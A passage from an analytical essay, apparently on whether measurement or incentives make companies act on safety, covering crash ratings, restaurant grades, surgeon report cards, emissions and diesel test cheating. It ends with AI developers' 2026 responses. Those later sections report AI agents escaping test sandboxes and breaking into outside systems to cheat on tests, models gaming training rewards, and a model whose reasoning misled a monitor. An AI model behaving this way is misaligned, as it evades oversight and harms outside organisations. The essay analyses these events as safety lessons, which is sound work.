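Since 1975, the law has required each operator to promise a payment if any American plant has a serious accident. Each would now pay up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a reason to watch each other, because one operator's carelessness can cost all the others money. If five AI developers each promised $10 billion in the same way, $50 billion would be available, more than twice what Trout thinks commercial insurers could supply to one developer.

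Price-Anderson is a less encouraging precedent for victims. Manufacturers and utilities had told Congress that they would not build reactors while they faced unlimited claims, and the Act's liability cap protected them from the largest claims. In the model's terms, the Act made operators pay reliably for a small part of the harm and excused them from the rest. Inspectors can also learn a reactor's weaknesses over decades because it changes little from year to year, whereas a frontier developer may replace its most capable AI model within months.

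## What better measurement did in other industries

Insurers covered nuclear plants before anyone had a good estimate of how likely an accident was. In some other industries, a new measure of harm came first, and researchers later studied whether it led companies to do more about safety. If missing knowledge holds companies back, a better measure should improve safety no matter who suffers the harm. If incentives matter more, it should improve safety mainly when the people who see it can reward or punish the company.

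### Crash tests and the people inside the car

Car buyers face much of the danger from a badly designed car themselves, and they can easily buy another brand. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has published crash ratings since 1995. By 2012, almost every new car had the top rating, "good", in the IIHS's main frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But drivers of these cars were still dying, and in about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them, only the front corner of the car had hit something. Such an impact often misses the strong rails that absorb most of the energy.

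IIHS then added a "small overlap" test, in which only 25% of the vehicle's width hits the barrier, at 40 miles per hour. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about 10% of vehicles rated good at first and 40% rated poor, but by 2023 virtually all rated good. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that 13 carmakers had redesigned models within about two years, for example by reinforcing the space around the occupants. Porsche added 110 pounds to one SUV specifically for the test, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*.

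The test may have shown some carmakers a weakness they hadn't noticed, but they could have found it sooner. Volvo had run a similar test on its own cars since the late 1980s, and its S60 was one of only two of the first 11 cars tested to earn a good rating. Engineers already knew how to strengthen a car's body. So the test probably changed carmakers' incentives more than their knowledge, because buyers could now see the results.

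Good safety ratings seem to sell cars. IIHS changes the requirements for its Top Safety Pick award almost every year, so a model can gain or lose the award without any change in its test results. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) used these changes and new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 to separate the effect of the award from a car's other qualities. They estimated that the award raises demand for a model by about 11%. If a carmaker would sell 100,000 of a model each year without the award and earns $2,000 on each (invented figures), the award is worth $22 million a year. Some of the effect comes from advertising, since carmakers promote the award. Many of the extra sales probably come from rivals, which gives every carmaker a reason to keep up, as in Tsoy's model of firms that compete on safety.

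The redesigns saved lives too. IIHS found that drivers of vehicles rated good in the small-overlap test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that the institute's crash tests together saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It values these lives at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers paid for the institute's work.

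That ratio leaves out what carmakers spent on redesigns. If the changes added $100 to the cost of each of about 15 million vehicles a year, the benefit would still be about 14 times the cost. Schumacher and her colleagues work for IIHS, and they compare the actual death toll with what it would have been if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen, even though carmakers would probably have made some of the improvements anyway. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out vehicles that IIHS never rated, some of which may have become safer because of the tests.

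Carmakers also concentrated on what IIHS measured. The small-overlap test at first hit only the driver's side, because every car has a driver. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one performed well enough for a good rating. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded up to 13 inches further on the passenger side than on the driver's side.

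This is the multitask problem again, although IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars quickly. IIHS began testing the passenger side in 2017, and nearly all the vehicles it tests now earn a good rating on both sides. Leaving the passenger side untested did limited harm because the testers could find the gap and close it within a few years.

### The same tests and the people outside the car

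European crash tests allow a cleaner comparison. Euro NCAP, a testing programme set up in 1997, gave cars separate ratings for how well they protected the adults inside and any pedestrian they hit. Both ratings involved the same testers, carmakers and buyers, but only the first concerned the buyer's own safety.

Ten years later, 97% of the 34 models Euro NCAP tested in one year received four or five stars out of five for adult protection (The Auto Channel, 2008). But 67% of the cars it tested in 2007 received just two stars out of four for pedestrian protection, according to What Car?'s *Euro NCAP changes crash ratings*. The European Commission called the industry's response on pedestrians "very poor" and expected it to improve only when new legislation came into force. Carmakers had been able to see their pedestrian scores for a decade, so a lack of measurement can't explain the difference.

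In 2009, Euro NCAP combined its ratings into one. To get five stars overall, a car now needed at least 25% of the available pedestrian points, rising to 60% in 2012. Van Ratingen (2008) calculated in *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP* that of 60 recent cars with five stars for adult protection, only 18 would get five stars under the full 2009 rules and none under those of 2012. Euro NCAP, which he ran, phased in the rules because carmakers might have kept their cars out of the scheme if it had suddenly become much stricter.

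Paine, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in pedestrian protection for vehicles rated by Australasian NCAP*, found that the average pedestrian protection score in Australia and New Zealand rose from 7.5 to 25, out of 36, between 2001 and 2017. They thought many of the changes could be inexpensive if designers planned for them early. The Ford Ranger, a pickup truck, received the highest pedestrian score of any vehicle Euro NCAP had tested at that point, even though carmakers had claimed that vehicles with high seats were hard to make safe for pedestrians.

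The separate pedestrian rating had done little by itself, but a combined rating can make buyers who want to protect themselves pay for other people's safety too. In 2012, the mining company BHP decided to buy only five-star vehicles and to require them from contractors at its sites, and Paine points out that pedestrian protection counted towards those stars. But Europe's laws on pedestrian protection also became stricter in these years, and carmakers sell many of the same models in Europe and Australia, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the combined rating.

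American regulators moved even more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began rating cars in 1978 but didn't decide to add pedestrian protection until November 2024, when its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) adopted most of Euro NCAP's methods. The agency later postponed the change to the 2027 model year. *NHTSA Delays New Car Rating Updates for One Year at Industry Request* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that carmakers had complained that the agency hadn't published the test procedures. That is a reasonable argument for a one-year delay, but it doesn't explain the previous 27 years, when Europe was already using such tests.

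A better measure of the buyer's own safety can even make outsiders less safe. Heavier cars protect their occupants but endanger people in other cars. Earlier studies that Duong and Scott cite suggest that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%. American crash ratings, however, compare a car only with others of similar weight, so they don't reward extra weight.

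Duong and Scott calculate that under such ratings, buyers would choose cars about 7 pounds heavier whenever the average car on the road became 100 pounds heavier. The switch would immediately cost other people up to $215 million in traffic deaths. These figures depend on a lot of modelling, but it is plausible that buyers would use more accurate information to protect themselves, even though this puts others at greater risk.

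### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Diners bear much of the harm from a dirty kitchen, and they can eat somewhere else. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County began to issue a grade card after each health inspection, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100. Many restaurants had to display the card in the window. Inspectors had already scored restaurants for years, and the cards gave that information to customers, so they are mainly a test of incentives.

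Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Before then, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, restaurants with an A earned 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant, while those with a B earned 0.7% more. Inspection scores rose by 5.3%.

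Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked for an effect on health. They found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The finding became a famous example of successful public disclosure. Nearly 30 cities, countries and other jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades.

Later evidence casts doubt on the health effect. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history was fading in the south of the state when the grade cards appeared. Contaminated eggs from one large ranch had apparently caused most of it. In 1998, reported salmonella cases per person fell by 20% in Los Angeles County, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

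Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of southern California, as if those counties had introduced the cards too, and found a similar "effect". When they used those counties as the comparison for Los Angeles and corrected the statistical model, the Los Angeles effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that admissions in Los Angeles still fell clearly more than in central and northern California. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That may be true, but salmonella in Orange County began to fall in 1996, before the cards existed, so the outbreak is the more convincing explanation.

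Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers responded. But without the health effect, it is hard to know how much cleaner the kitchens became. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a more recent study done with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. Restaurants that received a prominent warning were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that some of them fixed the problem.

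### Surgeons' report cards

Leslie doubted that the lesson from restaurants applied everywhere. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he warned that health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer, might aim for the best grade even if the criteria were poor. Something similar had already happened in heart surgery.

New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations in 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.2% in 1989 to 2.5% in 1992. Patients bore the harm from bad surgery and could in principle choose another surgeon, so this looks like an ideal case for published ratings.

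However, surgeons can choose their patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 people with a 1% risk of death and 10 people with a 15% risk. She should expect 2.4 deaths. If the state's formula puts the risk to the sickest patients at only 10%, it predicts 1.9 deaths, and she looks worse than average. If she turns those 10 patients away, she looks average. Her skill hasn't changed, and some of the people she refused may die without the operation.

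David Dranove and three colleagues tested for this in 2003 by comparing elderly heart-attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994. They included patients who didn't have surgery, so hospitals couldn't improve this result by turning people away. They found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. In a survey published in 1996, 63% of Pennsylvania heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

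Later research also found a benefit. In 2013, Jonathan Kolstad used data from Pennsylvania to separate two reasons why surgeons might improve after the report cards. They responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as to the prospect of gaining or losing patients. This is the best evidence for the knowledge explanation in any of these cases, because the surgeons seem not to have known how well they were doing. But the effect also depended on surgeons caring about their performance for its own sake, and surgeons who meet their patients may care more than a company whose victims are strangers.

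### Toxic emissions

Factory pollution mostly harms neighbours, who usually aren't the factory's customers. In 1986, two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, the US Congress required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. The government published the first figures, known as the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989. The law didn't limit how much a factory could release.

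In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied how journalists and investors reacted to the Toxics Release Inventory. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it was published. Investors had evidently learned something they expected to cost these companies money, perhaps through lawsuits, cleanup or new laws. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) later found that the reaction varies between industries.

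Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. If the inventory caused that fall, publishing the figures helped outsiders a great deal, even though the inventory set no legal limit on releases. Some managers seem to have been shocked by their own companies' totals. In 1988, before the government published any of the data, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years.

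There are two reasons to doubt the 40%. First, companies report their own releases, often from estimates. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, the monitors didn't show the large falls that companies had reported. Second, factories don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a threshold amount, so a small cut in use can remove all of a factory's releases from the reports. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the fall reported in Massachusetts.

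Publication may not have caused even the reductions that were real. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui found signs that reductions at oil refineries may have been a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet one legal limit can also capture chemicals that the limit doesn't cover.

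The pressure from publication also depends on who notices. In *Press and Leaks* (2012), Campa studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions. Sanders found that new inventory data also changed what households believed about local pollution. But neighbours who want to avoid a factory may have to sell their homes, which is much harder than choosing another restaurant.

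### Leaded petrol and carbon dioxide

Companies had warnings of serious harm from leaded petrol for decades before they removed the lead. American companies began selling it in 1923 because lead made engines run more smoothly. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The companies suspended sales in 1925, but resumed them the next year after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The committee asked for more research, and industry-funded scientists did most of it for the next 40 years, so the industry's weak incentive to look for harm helped to keep knowledge of that harm missing.

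Independent measurement did eventually matter, because it helped change the law. A national health survey showed that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking a fall in the use of leaded petrol. Partly because of this finding, the Environmental Protection Agency, which had been considering looser limits, instead cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90% in the mid-1980s, which forced refineries to invest.

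Drivers did not provide the same pressure. Most new American cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975, because lead ruins the equipment that cleans their exhaust. But leaded petrol was a few cents cheaper per gallon, and the harm from using it fell mostly on other people. Surveys in the early 1980s found that more than one in ten of these cars were running on it illegally.

Carbon dioxide has an even clearer record. Charles David Keeling began measuring it on a Hawaiian mountain in 1958, when air contained about 315 parts per million. It now contains more than 425. Anyone can look up the figure, yet the world's yearly emissions from fossil fuels have roughly quadrupled since 1960. Each person who burns fuel gets the full benefit and bears a tiny share of the harm, much of which falls on people not yet born.

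Missing knowledge played a part here too. Accurate carbon dioxide measurements show how fast the problem is growing, but they don't provide a cheap replacement for coal and oil. Solar panels and batteries were far too expensive for most uses until recently. In the model's terms, the world had good information about the danger long before it had remedies with a high k.

Studies of individual companies come closer to isolating the effect of incentives. In 2013, the United Kingdom began to require listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and colleagues found that these companies then cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. The plants in the study already reported their emissions to regulators, so the new rule mostly made the figures more visible. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues found that the European Union's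 carbon market reduced emissions by 14–16% at French manufacturers that needed a permit for each tonne they emitted. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that companies had affordable ways to cut emissions and did not use them until the disclosure rule or the permit requirement gave them a reason to.

### Diesel tests

Diesel cars show that a legally binding test can fall short when companies can predict exactly how it works. These cars emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs of people nearby. Regulators measured the emissions in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Between 2000 and 2014, the European Union cut the legal limit for new diesel cars by 84%, from 0.50 to 0.08 grams per kilometre. Emissions on real roads fell by only about 40%, and new cars emitted about seven times the limit on average.

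Some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million cars to detect the laboratory test, for instance from the position of the steering wheel, and turn up the emission controls only during the test. Other companies tuned their cars to the test conditions in ways that regulators had failed to forbid. Both groups knew how to reduce emissions, since their cars did so in the laboratory, but doing it on the road would have cost money or made the cars less convenient to own. Drivers couldn't see the difference in emissions and had little reason to care about it.

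Road tests exposed the software Volkswagen used to cheat on laboratory emissions tests. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The scandal has since cost the company more than €30 billion. Europe added road tests to its rules from 2017, and later diesel cars have been much cleaner. Better measurement worked well in this case because regulators could keep cars that failed the tests off the market.

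### How far the pattern goes

In each successful case, somebody who saw the measure could penalize the company for a bad result, and the company couldn't easily improve its score without improving safety. The cases also partly fit the idea that published measures work best when the people who read them bear the harm and can choose another seller. The strongest evidence for this is the difference between Euro NCAP's two ratings, because so little else differed. But the surgeons' report cards did harm even though their readers were the potential victims, and the toxics inventory may have helped people who weren't customers.

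These cases are not a random sample, because researchers tend to study measures that became famous through a success or a scandal, and a rating that everyone ignored leaves little to study. People may also be more willing to pay for a rating when they expect buyers to use it, so crash ratings may have succeeded partly because buyers already cared about safety. Ford's disappointing seat-belt campaign in 1956 came before many buyers cared. The cases also differ in how much the solution costs, as well as in who bears the harm. Strengthening the corner of a car is much cheaper than replacing the world's coal plants, so the failure to cut carbon dioxide would be less surprising than a failure to strengthen cars, even if each polluter bore all of the harm.

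With those limits in mind, different kinds of AI risk resemble different cases.

| Feature | Case outside AI | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer bears the harm and can switch | Ratings for people inside a car | An assistant that leaks a customer's data or makes expensive mistakes |
| The buyer sees the score but is not at risk | Separate ratings for pedestrians | A model that helps criminals attack someone else |
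| Everyone bears the harm, whichever company causes it | Carbon dioxide | Loss of human control over advanced systems |
| The seller can avoid difficult cases | Surgeons' report cards | A model that refuses harmless medical questions to lower its rate of harmful answers |
| The product can recognise the test | Diesel cars | A model that behaves better when it detects a safety test |

IIHS could compare its ratings with thousands of real deaths to learn whether cars with good scores were safer. AI developers can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. A partial substitute, suggested by the road tests of diesel cars, is to check how models behave in ordinary use, where they are less likely to act as if they were being tested.

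Euro NCAP's combined rating may be the most useful precedent. An AI rating could require a minimum score for resistance to criminal misuse before a model could get top marks for reliability, so that businesses buying a dependable assistant would also pay for the safety of strangers. This works only while the top rating is worth more to a developer than the extra protection costs, and some developers may choose to forgo the top rating. *Europe’s car safety framework needs ‘overhaul’*, from ETSC, a road safety group that wants stricter laws, reports that only about half of the new cars sold in Europe in 2013 had earned five stars from Euro NCAP in the previous few years. The popular Dacia Duster had three stars and did particularly badly in the pedestrian tests.

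## What companies did when AI tests and incidents revealed problems

An AI developer that tests its own model in private does not lose sales when the model does badly, as a carmaker does when its car does badly in a published crash test. Several developers have therefore written safety frameworks in which they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them.

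### Tests with a threshold

In early 2025, shortly before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a test suggested that the model might help terrorists make biological weapons. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya, citing an investigation by TIME, reports that staff studied the results for hours and still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by 10 days. In May it released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out through testing that this model would help someone make such weapons, so it added filters meant to block questions about them.

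An early version of the filters, which Anthropic's researchers described in January 2025, added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model and refused an extra 0.4% of ordinary requests. A year later, the company reported a version that added only about 1% to the computing power. Once Anthropic had to run filters on its best models all the time, it had a strong reason to make them more efficient, so the duty to use the filters may have helped to improve them.

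OpenAI added similar protections to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also as a precaution. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision.

A more disruptive case began on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" ability in cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI slowed the model's release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. Many research jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

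OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. If that activity made up a quarter of what the company spends on running models (an invented share), that spending would rise by 5%. Heath (2026) calls the monitoring overhead a substantial "compute tax" and suspects that a listed company's shares would have reacted strongly to an announcement like OpenAI's.

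Anthropic also gave up sales after a similar test result. In April, it decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. So there is some evidence that leading developers act on alarming test results, even when this costs them money. But OpenAI's case is weaker evidence, because it attributed its precautions to both a test result and a serious security incident it had suffered a few weeks earlier.

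Companies can also change what they have promised to do at a threshold before they reach it. Anthropic promised to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. It withdrew this promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Did companies with low grades improve?

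The Future of Life Institute's first AI safety index, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to a news report quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The grades are public, but a business choosing an AI assistant has little reason to consult them because, like Euro NCAP's separate rating for pedestrians, they mostly concern risks to other people.

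By July 2026, Anthropic had a C+ in the AI Safety Index, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C. OpenAI had fallen from a C+ in December 2025. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the three companies' scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, respectively, on a scale where a B is worth 3. Meta no longer had a failing grade and had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition. The reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework.

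In the same index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. One of the two places Meta gained came from xAI's fall. Both companies had received poor grades before, so the grades alone can't explain why one improved and the other declined.

Even the improvements may have had other causes. Five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A grade can also rise because a company discloses more. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time.

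The companies do worst on what the institute calls existential safety, their plans for keeping very advanced systems under control. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported that every company got a D or an F for this in December 2025. Seven months later, none had more than a C-, and most still had a D or worse. In the latest edition, the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

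The companies improved their published documents but retreated from promises to pause, as the incentive explanation predicts. Publishing a better document takes little effort and can raise a company's grade, while a promise to pause could let competitors overtake it. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, just before a series of incidents gave the companies much more reason to worry.

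### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their closed test environment. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

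OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and the staff on duty decided not to stop the test.

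Some people at OpenAI therefore knew part of the problem about six weeks before the breach. The information didn't reach the people who could act on it, so better tests would not have fixed this. A stronger incentive might have helped if it had led managers to set clearer rules for passing on warnings. OpenAI has since written such rules. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

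OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the written reasoning of the models in these tests, although it already did so for many models in training and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident.

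OpenAI had a reason to leave some safeguards off, since testers remove them to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous. It had also wrongly judged other activities to be riskier, a mistake a company can make even if it cares a great deal about the outcome. The unused safeguards are therefore weaker evidence of poor incentives than an unused remedy usually is.

Meta disclosed a similar incident within weeks, and Google confirmed one in September, according to The Indian Express. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and on July 30 reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its assessment of the incidents.

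Anthropic had therefore kept a record of the January incident for about seven months without knowing what it contained, until OpenAI's report prompted it to look. This shows that one company's disclosure can benefit a rival, and that a company can lack knowledge because nobody has searched its own records.

### What Anthropic's tests had missed

Anthropic provides the strongest support for the knowledge explanation in these cases. It writes that its auditing before release "did not warn us" that its models would behave this badly. The company tests its models extensively and had good reason to want to find such behaviour, because the incidents were embarrassing and harmed outsiders.

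The incidents occurred during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. Anthropic had never tested how a model would behave when it saw conflicting evidence about whether its environment was real and had no permitted way to finish the task.

After the incidents, the company built such a test. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The company could evidently measure this behaviour once it knew what to look for, although models may act differently in a simulation.

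Some of the missing knowledge is harder to supply. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Spending more to run that monitor more often would not have solved the problem.

But preventing these incidents did not require new knowledge about how AI models behave. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied mostly on that one precaution and had nothing in place to catch a mistake in it. Checking a network connection is ordinary security work. Ignorance about the models may explain why Anthropic thought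 one precaution was enough, but not why nobody checked that it was in place.

Speed also seems to have played a part. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks for its models faster than it could check them for flaws, such as ways to cheat. Even when an automated monitor flagged a task, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the warning and left the task in use. Anthropic chose how fast to produce the tasks, and a slower pace would have left more time to check them.

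To learn how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. Several of the company's released models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. The experiment suggests that checking training tasks prevents some dangerous behaviour, so it is evidence about k in the model of a company's choice.

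### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed what they did during 2026, and Anthropic had started before the summer.

| When | What the company had learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February, Anthropic | A model in training was learning to game its rewards | Discarded three days of training |
| April, Anthropic | Mythos was a likely target for well-equipped attackers, and many training tasks had flaws | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and froze changes to training tasks for about a month |
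| July and August, OpenAI | Its agents had entered outside systems, and Astra might be a critical cyber risk | Stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |
| August, Anthropic | Its models had also entered outside systems | Paused some tests and several weeks of higher-risk training |

Anthropic dates its move of 150 engineers to early April, months before any public scandal. The move was a response to what the company had learned about its own model, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presents it alongside the company's response to the incidents. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training tasks and put each affected task back into use only after fixing it.

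These changes cost more than finding out what had gone wrong. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4–15 million on computing power to investigate the breach. If an engineer costs $1 million a year (an invented figure), moving 150 of them for three months costs about $38 million, not counting the value of the new features they would otherwise have built.

The companies learned from the incidents, but the incidents also changed their incentives. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states told it to preserve documents. Employees also pressured the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter within hours.

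Fear may also have mattered. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". Trout's point that people ignore disasters they can't easily imagine would explain such a reaction. Altman had long known that agents might escape a test, but the breach made the danger seem more real.

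Anthropic's pauses are better evidence than OpenAI's that information can change a company's behavior without a public reward, because Anthropic said little about them at the time. It had argued that a company following its safety rules had no immediate need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI as the first of the two to announce a pause. Anthropic did not reveal until the end of August that it had also paused some work.

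Neither company stopped for long. By the time Anthropic announced its pauses, it had resumed most of the training it had paused. OpenAI continued its smaller training runs and product work throughout, and has since released an Astra model. Several senior staff who had worked on safety at OpenAI also left around this time, though their departures alone don't show that the company was doing less on safety.

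### Outside evaluators and a six-week delay

In September, Amodei said he wanted the whole industry to slow down because AI was speeding up AI development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a group of badly behaved agents could do. The incident did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

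His first proposal was that each developer give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not its rivals followed, and Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators had begun work by November. Separately, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wide access for at least eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

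Embedded evaluators could address one of the gaps in knowledge by telling outsiders whether a company does what it promises. They can also look at how a model is trained, which might reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Amodei describes their job as checking safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess models, but he doesn't give them the power to stop a training run. Their effect therefore depends on whether anyone rewards or punishes the company for what they find.

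Anthropic took a more expensive step on November 30, when it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for the model's files and better alignment before starting. He denied that any specific incident had caused the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

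If the summer's incidents contributed, they did so indirectly, by changing what Amodei thought was prudent. That would still be a case of new knowledge leading to more safety work. The delay could also cost Anthropic money. If it reduced revenue by 5% for six weeks (an invented figure), the company would lose nearly $400 million at its third-quarter rate of sales.

The delay probably does much less to slow dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues and the company can make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but even a week would be small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

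This estimate counts only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal or less likely to deceive people, the pause could be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't yet judge whether Anthropic has used the time this way. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and needed the computing power for later stages anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

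### Larger steps depend on rivals and governments

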